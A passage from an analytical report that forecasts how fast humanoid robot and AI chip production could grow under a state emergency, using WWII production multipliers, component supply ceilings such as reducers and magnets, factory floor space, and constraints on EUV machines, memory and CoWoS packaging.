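| Doubling time before the shock is 12 months | 4.4 | 17 |
| Doubling time before the shock is 6 months | 35 | 136 |
| Shock hits a year earlier, same trend | 12 | 75 |
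| Growth speeds up only after a year | 6.3 | 15 |
| Output stays flat for the first year | 2.5 | 6.1 |

A shock at the end of 2028 gives the same result as a year's delay, because either leaves two years instead of three for the emergency to affect production.

The forecast depends most on the doubling time before the shock, which is also the input with the least evidence. Denain and Rivière extrapolate that humanoid production would reach about 75 million a year in 2031 if it kept doubling every six months. That implies about 19 million in 2030 without an emergency, which is near the middle of their range for an emergency. Anyone reusing the forecast should replace the assumed 200,000 and nine months with figures based on actual counts as soon as those exist.

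Quadrupeds have a more reliable trend. The same calculation, starting from 500,000 a year at the end of 2027 with a ten-month doubling time, gives 17 to 65 million a year by the end of 2030. This is close to the published range of 15 to 60 million.

### Rubber and drones

The case for dropping rubber is that its growth rate mostly reflects its low starting output. Production of GR-S, a styrene rubber and the main wartime type, rose 49-fold from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 tons in 1943, according to PSLC, an educational site about polymers. It then grew 3.7-fold in 1944 and only 1.1-fold in 1945.

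But tank production also started from almost nothing, and it is in the range, so a small base isn't a consistent reason to leave out rubber. Humanoids arguably have more in common with rubber in 1940 than with fighter aircraft, since the industry that would have to supply them barely exists.

A better reason not to use 4.65 as a factor is that it would count the advantage of a tiny base twice. Rubber output was flat before the shock, so the factor includes all the growth that came from starting at a tiny base. Humanoid production is already growing 2.5-fold a year, partly because its own base is tiny. Multiplying that rate by 4.65 would give 322 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, while growth at rubber's actual rate of 4.65-fold a year would give 20 million. Rubber is therefore poor evidence of how much an emergency speeds up an industry that is already growing, though it is useful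 for estimating how fast a new industry can grow under state urgency.

Leaving out drones is harder to defend. The worldwide series probably hides much faster growth in Ukraine, but that is a reason to look for better data rather than leave drones out. Denain and Rivière themselves cite Ukraine-war drones as an example when they introduce the 1.4–2.2 range. Without drones, the range includes no case in which a large emergency hardly changed the trend. Including them lowers the bottom of the humanoid forecast from 8.8 to 5.4 million, a modest change compared with the others in the table.

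### Choosing the dates

Each factor also depends on when the forecaster starts and stops the clock. WW2 Weapons' *U.S. arms production*, a compilation drawn from printed statistical surveys, gives these figures for American fighters:

| Year | Fighters built | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1,162 | |
| 1941 | 4,416 | 3.8 |
| 1942 | 10,769 | 2.4 |
| 1943 | 23,988 | 2.2 |
| 1944 | 38,873 | 1.6 |

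The average from 1940 to 1943 is 2.74, close to Denain and Rivière's 2.8. Using the 1941 to 1944 average of 2.07 instead would lower the factor from 2.24 to 1.65 and the top of the humanoid forecast from 34 million to 14 million. If the shock was Pearl Harbor, at the end of 1941, fighter production was growing faster before the shock than after it.

Total military purchasing, which was not selected for its fast growth, shows the same sensitivity. *Procurement* (Crawford and Cook, 1952), part of the US Army's official statistical history, estimates the value of everything delivered to the War Department in each quarter. Deliveries in the last quarter of 1941 were 3.1 times those of a year earlier. They grew 3.9-fold over the next year and 1.4-fold over the year after that. The acceleration factor measured at Pearl Harbor is therefore about 1.26 (3.9 / 3.1), and the acceleration lasted one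 year.

1940 is still the better starting point for a country that has only just recognized an emergency, and a three-year window suits a three-year forecast. The 1940–1943 average is therefore a fair choice for humanoids in 2030, but it would overstate growth for a five-year forecast or for a country that has already been mobilizing for a year.

The 331 tanks usually listed under 1940 were delivered from July 1939 to December 1940, according to Crawford and Cook's table. If the Army received them evenly over those 18 months, the yearly rate was 221, and the average multiplier to 1943 rises from 4.47 to 5.1. The multiplier before the shock is even less reliable, because the prewar Army built so few tanks that a single order could double or halve the trend.

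The starting date also determines whether to subtract a delay. Growth measured from 1940 already includes the months spent building the Detroit Tank Arsenal, so subtracting another year for construction would count that delay twice. Denain and Rivière apply their factors for three full years. They account for the delay only in their separate estimate from factories and parts, which assumes about two years of full-speed production by the end of 2030. That's one reason the second estimate, 5 to 10 million humanoids, is lower.

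If a forecaster does subtract a delay, subtracting only construction time may not be enough. The US rubber program of World War II took 29 months to get from its basic design in November 1940 to its first finished plant for butadiene, the ingredient everyone expected to be hardest to supply, in April 1943 (Field 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*). Construction accounts for at most 16 of those months, because no butadiene plant was under way at the time of Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, had canceled the program in February 1941 because he did not want to spend public money on "expensive plants" short of an extraordinary emergency. A forecast that starts from the day a government could have known about a danger also has to allow for the time officials may take to act on it.

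### Multiplying or adding

The six cases don't require the forecaster to multiply. An emergency might instead add a fixed amount to the annual multiplier, or push any industry toward a maximum rate that depends little on its earlier trend. The three rules give very different forecasts for humanoids. The figures are again in millions a year at the end of 2030, starting from the same 200,000 with no delay.

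| Case | Multiply by the factor | Add the increase | Copy the rate after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters | 36 | 13 | 4.4 |
| US tanks | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Soviet tanks | 9.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber | 322 | 47 | 20 |
| World FPV drones | 5.4 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| US and EU shells | 16 | 6.7 | 1.0 |

Every rule gives nearly the same answer when based on tanks, because tank output was already growing about as fast before the shock as Denain and Rivière assume for humanoids. In the other five cases, output had been growing by at most a third a year. Tanks are therefore the only comparable case, and that case rests on a few dozen prewar tanks, so we can't tell from the data which rule is right.

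Multiplying the existing growth rate looks least plausible for products that already sell in large numbers or are growing very fast. Wheeled robots, which are mostly vacuum cleaners, already sell about 33 million a year. If sales followed their current trend to the end of 2027 and annual growth was then multiplied by 2.2 for three years, factories would be making about 950 million a year. For humanoids, the same factor requires production to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years. None of the six cases kept up that pace, although tanks come close if the 1940 figure is spread over 18 months. Copying the growth rate from a past case can instead give a forecast that is too low. The rates for shells, drones and Soviet tanks are all below the 2.52-fold annual growth expected for humanoids without an emergency, so copying any of them would predict that an emergency slows growth.

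Wartime experience therefore supports at most about 20 million a year by the end of 2030, and the upper half of the published range is higher than that. An emergency over robots could still differ from all of these cases. As Denain and Rivière point out, the market for a machine that replaces manual labor could be far larger than any in the table, which would attract more capital and more effort to remove each bottleneck. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which high demand alone doesn't do.

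### A billion robots from car factories

Todd gets much larger numbers by starting from the size of the car industry. Half the mass of a year's cars would make 844 million humanoids, which Todd rounds to a billion a year. Todd guesses that this would take under five years, based on carmakers' switch to military production in a matter of years during the Second World War. Todd presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible it is.

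In the online discussion of the post, one reader supported the estimate by recalling that combat aircraft output rose about tenfold in a year or two and then roughly doubled every year. The reader guessed from this that annual humanoid production could grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. But on the aircraft pattern the reader described, even two years of tenfold growth followed by three doublings would bring production to only 8 million a year. Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years sounded like a lot, and that wartime industry hadn't quite achieved it.

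Fighter production never grew more than 3.8-fold in a year. Tank output grew 12-fold in 1941 and output of GR-S synthetic rubber grew 49-fold in 1943, but both started from almost nothing and neither grew nearly that fast again. At the average growth rate for American tanks, production of 10,000 robots a year would reach 18 million a year after five years and a billion a year after almost eight. At the average rate for fighters, reaching a billion a year would take about 11 years.

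Part of the gap between Todd's forecast and Denain and Rivière's comes from their different starting points. If production starts at 200,000 robots a year instead of 10,000, reaching a billion in five years requires 5.5-fold annual growth, almost exactly the top rate in Denain and Rivière's scenario. That scenario would reach Todd's figure if its fastest growth continued for two more years. Growth in fighter and tank production slowed every year, which suggests that it wouldn't.

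Todd could fairly reply that growth rates are the wrong measure for conversion, because a car plant that switches to robots adds its whole capacity at once, however few robots the world made the year before. American carmakers moved almost entirely to war work within months of the 1942 ban on civilian cars, so five years is not an absurd time for an industry to change products. How much of its capacity would carry over is much less certain. In the early 1940s, estimates of the share of the car industry that could switch ran from 15% to 50%. Applied to 844 million robots, those shares give about 130 to 420 million. Another reader objected that people would still want cars. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still yield half a billion robots, which is a reasonable answer for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

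A commenter under Todd's post argues that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because a big car plant depends on several tiers of suppliers across a region and stops when one of them fails to deliver. The commenter adds that robots need much tighter tolerances than cars, and that each one would need calibrating after assembly. On this view, the closest comparisons are surgical robots and chipmaking equipment, which cost millions of dollars each, and getting from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

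The point about suppliers is good, and Todd's calculation doesn't address it, but the comparison with chipmaking equipment is overstated. Factories make tens of thousands of quadruped robots a year, and Denain and Rivière report that entry-level models now cost about $1,600, so robots with many precise joints are already in mass production. They also note that precision gearboxes need tolerances of micrometers rather than nanometers and don't require clean rooms.

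Without the car plants, Todd expects the build-up to take much longer, since large industries typically need decades to grow. Many big companies have sustained growth of about 30% a year, which Todd treats as a lower bound. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 44 years. A speaker in Asterisk allows 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, which assumes faster growth. If those are yearly totals and production starts from 2025's 16,000 humanoids, output would have to grow 1.5-fold to 3-fold a year. Most of the six emergencies reached rates in that range, but fighter production had slowed to 1.6-fold growth by its fourth year, and the Asterisk estimate requires rapid growth for at least ten years.

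## What limits robot production

Growth rates alone don't show which part of a robot would run out first. To find that, a forecaster divides the world's yearly output of each part by the number of those parts in one robot. The result is the component ceiling, or the most robots a year that present supply would allow if all of it went into robots. Since a robot needs all of its parts, the lowest ceiling is the limit:

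robots per year ≤ the smallest value of (world output of a part ÷ number per robot)

Denain and Rivière made this calculation for the main parts of a humanoid. Most of the ceilings are too high to limit production. For example, factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

Precision reducers are much scarcer. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 fairly simple humanoids at six each. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 robots at four each. That many robots would be about 31 times the number of humanoids built in 2025.

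| Part | Humanoids a year that world supply allows |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Public data on screws, sensors, encoders and motors are scarce, and Denain and Rivière think their figures for these parts are probably too low.

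Different kinds of robot also draw on the same supply of parts. The ceilings imply that a quadruped takes four planetary reducers, so the 81,000 quadrupeds built in 2025 used about 324,000, and the 16,000 humanoids used 96,000. Together they used 14% of world supply. The rest went into other machines, including the industrial arms that many factories depend on.

Designers have some freedom to swap one gear for another. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3, describes all three types as proven in industry. Strain wave gears, for instance, can also drive knees and hips if the motor is strong enough. If any gear could work in any joint, 17 million gears at 22 per robot would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids a year, only a modest improvement on 500,000.

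### The count of strain wave gears

The estimate that strain wave gears limit production to a million humanoids a year assumes world output of 12 million gears, which may be far too high. *Harmonic Drive, JP3608600008* (2026), a stock-market report that relays market research, puts 2024 production at 2.41 million, enough for only about 200,000 humanoids at 12 gears each.

Relayed market research is weak evidence, but the makers' capacities also suggest that world output is below 12 million gears a year. The Japanese market leader, Harmonic Drive Systems, can make 3.47 million in 2026, according to 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026), a summary of brokers' research. Its Chinese rival Leaderdrive had capacity for 640,000 in 2025, according to 中财网's *人形机器人需求爆发 绿的谐波产能扩张抢占万亿空间* (2026). 虎嗅网's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B* (2026) reports that another Chinese maker, Laifual, had capacity for 270,000 in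 the first half of 2026. If Laifual's half-year figure is doubled, the three companies' capacity totals about 4.65 million a year. Smaller firms would have to make more than 7 million for world output to reach 12 million, yet McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes an industry dominated by a small group of manufacturers.

The ceiling therefore looks more likely to be 200,000 to 400,000 humanoids than a million, which would make strain wave gears the tightest limit. McKinsey also considers them harder to scale than cycloidal gears, because they need finer tolerances and fewer firms make them. The figure for cycloidal gears may instead be too low. Nabtesco, the largest maker, planned to reach 2 million a year by 2026, which would equal Denain and Rivière's figure for the whole world.

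### Dexterous hands

Robots with good hands would hit these limits much sooner. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and 50 in its two hands combined, while Denain and Rivière count 50 in each hand. The table shows both counts, assuming each hand actuator needs one motor and one small strain wave gear.

| | Simple hands | 50 hand actuators | 100 hand actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
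| Strain wave gears per robot | 12 | 62 | 112 |
| Ceiling if the world makes 12 million gears | 1,000,000 | 194,000 | 107,000 |
| Ceiling if it makes 2.41 million | 201,000 | 39,000 | 22,000 |
| Servo motors per robot | 22 | 72 | 122 |
| Ceiling if it makes 100 million motors | 4.5 million | 1.4 million | 820,000 |

Hands that move the fingers with tendons could need fewer gears, but finger gears are so small that existing production lines may be unable to make them. Gears of 52 mm or less made up 10.6% of Laifual's shipments in the first half of 2026, or about 25,000 gears, and most finger gears would have to be much smaller than 52 mm. Motors 6 to 8 mm across also strain manufacturing methods and materials, according to a supplier quoted by 张 (2026) in *世界机器人大会上，专家热议——人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫*.

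A government in a hurry could choose robots with simpler hands. Denain and Rivière note that warehouse work and light manufacturing, which are likely to create much of the early demand, don't require full dexterity. Better software can also make up for a crude hand. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done precise tasks with simple grippers.

### Factories

Assembly plants are easier to add. A fast Chinese build takes 6 to 9 months, refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10, and building a new Western plant takes two years or more. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, though Chinese factories more often take 10 to 12. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric cars.

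Tesla is trying both approaches for Optimus. It broke ground on a robot plant in Texas in late March 2026, and the steel frame was nearly complete six months later, according to 财联社's *特斯拉得州机器人工厂主结构接近完工 稳步推进2027年量产计划* (2026). Joe Tegtmeyer, who films the site by drone, expects production to begin later in 2027. If that means the last few months of the year, the plant will have taken about 18 to 21 months. In Fremont, California, Tesla has closed its Model S and Model X lines to make room for robots. 财联社 reports that Fremont began volume production in January, but Tesla's second-quarter report still listed both plants as under construction, according to 金融界's *曝特斯拉得州 Optimus 机器人工厂主结构接近完工，投产仍需时日* (2026).

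To estimate how much floor space a large program would need, Denain and Rivière start from Agility's RoboFab, which has 70,000 square feet, and assume that it will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year:

6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year

10 million robots ÷ 0.09 ≈ 111 million square feet

The density of 0.09 robots per square foot is a guess about a factory that now makes at most 500 robots a year. At the factory's current output per square foot, making 10 million robots a year would need 1.4 billion square feet. The guess is believable because car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, and a car is much larger than a robot.

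Denain and Rivière equate this floor space to about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, which assumes that the Texas factory has about 5.5 million square feet. If it has 10 million, the same space equals 11 such factories. Measured in plants the size of Ford's in Louisville, it equals 37. The total in square feet is therefore safer to reuse than the factory count. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 40,000 construction workers depends on the same conversion, since it allows 2,000 workers for each of 20 plants.

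The number of operating staff is even less certain. Denain and Rivière suggest 40,000 to 120,000, based on battery and car plants. But Agility plans 500 workers for RoboFab, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 111 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, but counting on the sixfold saving needed to reach even 120,000 is optimistic when no large humanoid plant has opened yet.

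The floor-space figure is also useful for checking company targets. Elon Musk's long-term goal for the new Texas plant is 10 million robots a year. The building is to be a little over 4,000 feet long and narrower than Tesla's existing car factory beside it. At 0.09 robots per square foot, a three-story building of that length would have to be about 9,000 feet wide to meet the goal. Tesla would need to make many times more robots per square foot than Denain and Rivière assume, so forecasters shouldn't treat the 10 million as planned capacity.

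### How fast reducer output could expand

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without an emergency, which they say is consistent with makers' expansion plans. In an emergency, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold.

The 2026 plans of the three strain wave gear makers are less ambitious. Leaderdrive is building capacity for another million gears a year, but has delayed completion from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. Laifual is expanding to 800,000 a year. If Harmonic Drive Systems adds no capacity, the three companies' combined capacity will rise from about 4.65 million to 5.9 million gears a year, or 27%.

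Output could still double by 2028, because existing plants have spare capacity. Leaderdrive used 68% of its capacity in 2025. Harmonic Drive Systems' annual filing, *有価証券報告書* (2026), shows sales of 59.6 billion yen in the year to March 2026, down from 71.5 billion three years earlier. Quadrupling output by 2030 would require plants that these firms have not announced.

Laifual, a gear maker, expanded quickly once it had orders. It shipped 239,500 gears in the first half of 2026, 2.1 times as many as a year earlier, while its cost per gear fell by 27%. It was using 95% of its capacity and had orders for more than 400,000 gears at the end of July. A tenfold increase in production in three years requires 2.15-fold growth a year, so the whole industry would have to sustain roughly Laifual's current growth rate. A 30-fold increase over the same period requires 3.1-fold growth a year, faster than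 American fighter production grew after 1940.

Some suppliers expect to grow faster still. The Shanghai firm EYOU sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). That is the company's own forecast, and a million joints would be enough for only about 36,000 bodies like Optimus's. An executive at the carmaker Chery told Tao and Zhang that about 70% of the car industry's capabilities, mostly those of its suppliers, can transfer to robots. If that is even roughly right, the transfer would help more with housings, motors and circuit boards than with gears.

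New manufacturing methods might increase production more than new factories would. Most makers machine their reducers, which is slow, but the German parts company Schaeffler has told Zhang that it can stamp one type. Bezold and colleagues identify a shortage of high-precision grinding machines as a limit on making more precision screws. A government that wanted many more screws in 2029 would have to order the grinders well before robot makers ordered the screws, as the Defense Plant Corporation did with machine tools in 1941.

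### Magnets as a limit that a rival can impose

The component ceilings assume that robot makers can get parts wherever they are, but for magnets that depends on China. Most humanoid joints use permanent-magnet motors, and the strongest magnets contain rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate and refine. According to McKinsey, China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its magnet processing and refining capacity. A country that China cut off would have to share the remaining 10% of that capacity with every other buyer outside China, including makers of cars and weapons. Musk has said magnet supply has already affected Optimus production.

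Three sets of Chinese controls matter here. Their status in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Case-by-case export licenses for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider controls on five more rare earths, processing technology and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to US military users (2024) | In force |

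The first affects robots most directly. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the seven elements include dysprosium and terbium, which makers of high-performance magnets need. Case-by-case licensing also lets Beijing slow deliveries to a particular buyer without announcing a ban.

China announced the latest suspension of the wider controls on November 9, one day before they were due to return. The suspension lasts only two months, while the two governments negotiate a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Forecasts made after January 10 will need to account for whether China has extended it again.

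An American emergency program might lose part of its magnet supply if the Pentagon ordered the robots, because China could then treat their magnets as military goods and block them under the military ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban stayed in place when China paused its restrictions on gallium and other minerals.

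The United States and its allies have less leverage over China's supply of joints. Harmonic Drive Systems has about three-quarters of the strain wave capacity counted above, and Japan could stop it from selling to China. But Leaderdrive and Laifual could still supply it, and EYOU's brand director told Tao and Zhang that joint makers around Shanghai can already buy essentially everything they need in China.

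### The range for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière apply these limits to the scenario they used for their historical projection, in which demand surges at the end of 2027 and building plants takes up much of 2028. The figures are annualized rates for the end of 2030.

| Humanoids a year | Denain and Rivière's judgment |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time |
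| Above 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

The range closely follows the estimates of reducer supply. Four times today's reducer supply would allow 2 million humanoids a year, and 10 to 30 times would allow 5 to 15 million.

Humanoids would compete for planetary reducers with quadrupeds, for which the same study's central estimate is 8 to 15 million a year. Building 5 million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds a year would take 62 million reducers, about 21 times today's output. Building 10 million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds would take 120 million, or 40 times today's output, which is more than Denain and Rivière think is possible even in an emergency. A government could give humanoids priority, but then it would get far fewer quadrupeds.

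If the lower count of strain wave gears is right, the world makes 2.41 million a year. A 10- to 30-fold increase would then supply enough for only 2 to 6 million humanoids a year, unless designers switched to other gears. Five million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is therefore much easier to defend than 10 million.

### When supply isn't the limit

Humanoid production in 2025 was far below even the lowest ceiling for robots with simple hands, because most humanoids could do little useful work. In a separate report on robot capabilities, Epoch AI identifies the main bottleneck as handling new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but slowness alone need not make them useless. A robot that works 20 hours a day at those speeds does as much as a person does in 2 to 7 hours.

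Sales figures suggest the same. In November 2025, Harmonic Drive Systems expected 2.5 billion yen of humanoid orders for the year (*This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders*, 2025). That is about 4% of its actual total sales for the year. The company thought these orders might double or triple the following year. Li wrote in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (September 2026) that mass production in China was outrunning proven demand.

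State compulsion can't make robots more capable, but it could do two things. The quicker is to divert parts. Humanoids and quadrupeds use only about 14% of planetary reducers, so a priority order could give their makers several times as many by taking them from other industries, without any new gear plants.

The other is to remove the suppliers' risk, which a government could do by promising to buy the gears. According to McKinsey, suppliers won't build dedicated lines until they can count on several years of orders, but without those lines robots stay too expensive to attract the orders. Some robot makers, such as China's Unitree, are also developing their own reducers, so an outside supplier may lose a customer just as its new plant opens.

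Buying large numbers of finished robots early would be a worse use of the money. If they last three years, as Todd assumes, many would wear out or become obsolete before the software was good enough to use them. Gear plants and grinding machines would keep more of their value, but Bezold and colleagues find that humanoid makers have not settled on a standard design, so a government could pay for the wrong kind of gear. It would therefore have good reason to also fund assembly lines that can handle many models of gear, like the one Leaderdrive is spending 100 million yuan to develop.

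## What limits AI chip production

AI chip makers have more orders than they can fill, while humanoid makers are still looking for buyers. TSMC makes most of the leading chips, and in September 2026 its two most advanced processes (3 nm and 2 nm) and its CoWoS packaging lines were all short of capacity (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026). To raise output, a government would therefore have to find and expand the stage that limits production, because only promising to buy more chips would change little.

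| Stage | Level in 2026 | Annual multiplier | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | about 65 a year | 1.48 | over a year from order to delivery |
| Leading-edge fabs | perhaps 300,000 wafers a month | about 1.2 | 2 to 3.5 years to build |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 90 million stacks a year | about 1.4 | five months from wafer to finished AI chip |
| Advanced packaging | 130,000 wafers a month by December | 1.86 | 7 to 9 months for machines |
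| Power | about 8 GW for Nvidia's new chips | 1.7 | often years for a grid connection |

The figures for fabs, memory and power are rough estimates, and the reasoning behind them follows.

### Lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit onto a wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Nearly all are a standard type that ASML calls low-NA. According to the *Financial performance* section of its annual report, ASML sold 42 of these in 2024 and 44 in 2025, plus six of a newer type.

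ASML has kept raising its targets since then. ITdaily's *ASML aims to produce 60 EUV machines in 2026* reports April targets of 60 machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) estimated its low-NA capacity at about 65 machines for 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring output to about 85 and then 110. By October, it expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028 and was looking for ways to add more than 30% for 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

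Much of the increase could come from working faster in the same clean rooms. Building and testing a machine took about 22 weeks until recently, and ASML wants to cut that to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. At 15.5 weeks, ASML would build 42% more machines a year in the same space, which would cover the whole increase for 2027 if its suppliers kept up. The company is shortening its tests and giving production the clean-room space its researchers had been using, and a wartime production board would probably have asked for similar changes.

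Even so, buyers wait more than a year for a machine, and ASML had sold nearly all of its 2027 output by July, so an emergency order would mostly take machines from another chipmaker. Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* quotes TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar's estimate that TSMC could get 38 of 88 machines in 2027, when it wants about 45. ASML's plans already allow for Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk hopes to build in Texas, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*.

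Fabs use EUV machines for many years, so wafer capacity grows much more slowly than ASML's sales. If chipmakers had around 300 machines at the start of 2026, adding 65 that year would increase the total by 22%, and adding 85 in 2027 would increase it by another 23%. ASML also sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers, so capacity would grow somewhat faster than the number of machines.

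### Leading-edge fabs

New fabs take longer to build than anything else in the chain. TSMC broke ground on its first 5 nm plant in Tainan, Taiwan, in January 2018 and began volume production about 27 months later. Its first plant in Arizona took around three and a half years, from spring 2021 to the end of 2024, and TSMC blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 32 months, from April 2022 to December 2024, although it makes older kinds of chip that don't need EUV machines.

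If an emergency began at the end of 2027, as in Denain and Rivière's scenario for robots, a fab started then would begin volume production in spring 2030 in Taiwan or mid-2031 in Arizona. New sites would therefore add very little chip output to a three-year forecast. Waiving permits would help mainly in countries where permits are slow, and it would not fix the shortage of installers.

Converting an older fab avoids most of the construction because the building and clean room already exist. According to Sankar, TSMC is converting some of its 28 nm capacity in Taiwan to 3 nm. This is the chip industry's nearest equivalent to making tanks in a car plant, and it has a similar weakness, since a 3 nm line still needs EUV machines.

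TSMC doesn't lack money. According to Sankar, it is expected to invest $56–60 billion in 2026, $80 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. The US Defense Department's entire fiscal 2027 request for Defense Production Act work is well under half of what TSMC may invest that year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that TSMC's dollar revenue is also on course to grow 44% in 2026.

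### High-bandwidth memory

No public count of HBM stacks is as good as ASML's count of machines, but world output can be estimated from Nvidia's use. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips need eight stacks each, or about 47 million in total, which puts world output at about 91 million stacks. That is enough for at most 11.3 million chips of this kind. Giving Nvidia all the HBM would not quite double its output, and it would leave Google, Amazon and AMD with none for their own AI chips.

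Nvidia used roughly 33 million memory stacks in 2025, counting eight for each Blackwell and five or six for each older chip. Its use is growing about 1.4-fold a year, and newer stacks hold more data. Epoch AI reports that the shortage is bad enough that Nvidia is downgrading the memory in its flagship chip for 2027.

The shortage may be partly due to memory makers being slow to buy equipment. ASML's sales of machines to them fell from €8.6 billion in 2024 to €8.4 billion in 2025. ASML expected these sales to rise 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for advanced logic, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. New capacity takes a long time to install, so much of the extra memory will probably arrive in 2027 or later.

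HBM is made from DRAM, the same basic type of memory that phones and PCs use, so memory makers can move wafers from one market to the other. TNW notes that the shortage of memory for AI is already raising the price of consumer electronics. This suggests that memory makers are moving wafers to HBM without a government order. A state could push them to move more, but they would also need more equipment to stack the dies.

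### Packaging as a worked example

Public data on CoWoS are more detailed than for any other stage, though they come from suppliers rather than TSMC. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) repeats what equipment makers told a Taiwanese trade paper in July.

| Year | CoWoS wafers a month | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30,000 | |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 2.33 |
| 2026, year-end | 130,000 | 1.86 |
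| 2027, low target | 200,000 | 1.54 |
| 2027, optimistic view | 240,000–260,000 | 1.85–2.00 |

The 2024 figure was somewhat above 30,000. If it was 35,000, capacity doubled in 2025 rather than growing 2.33-fold. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives a slower forecast for the years ahead. It reports that TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028. If that means the end of the year, growth from 2026 averages only 1.41-fold a year.

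TSMC originally planned to reach 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, or 1.57-fold growth. It has since raised that target to more than 130,000, or about 1.86-fold growth, and builders work around the clock at almost all of its new plants. The new target is about 1.18 times the old one. This roughly measures how much a rich company in a hurry can speed up its own plans, and a government would have to improve on it.

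Equipment deliveries are harder to speed up. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months from order to shipment, and in July TSMC had not yet divided its orders among the suppliers, who feared a price war and late deliveries. To have machines by the end of 2027, TSMC must order them by March to May of that year, or earlier if it needs time to install them. If a government declared an emergency on December 31, 2027 and only then ordered machines, the first would arrive in August 2028 at the earliest.

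TSMC can't get much more from its existing lines either. Chen reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026) that its CoWoS yield is above 98%, so perfect yield would add at most about 2% to output. Outside packaging firms are expanding, according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). TSMC had not confirmed the price rise described in *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware, October). A higher price would change who gets the capacity but wouldn't add any in the short run.

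Each wafer also yields fewer packages as packages get bigger. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's largest package will grow from 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can print at once in 2026 to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. If every customer used the largest size available each year, 1.54 times as many wafers in 2027 as in 2026 would yield 11% fewer packages. Most customers won't, but multiplying today's chip count by the growth in CoWoS wafers will probably overestimate chip production.

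### More chips or better chips

Epoch AI estimates from quarterly sales that AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). At that rate, it doubles every seven months. During the Second World War, American fighter output grew 2.8-fold a year and tank output 4.47-fold. Measured by computing power, AI chip production is already growing at a wartime pace without government compulsion.

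The number of chips is growing much more slowly. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales. The computing power for 2025 is calculated as if Nvidia sold the same mix of chips in November and December as in October.

| Year | Nvidia chips (millions) | Multiplier | H100e (millions) | Multiplier | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | | 1.1 | | 0.85 |
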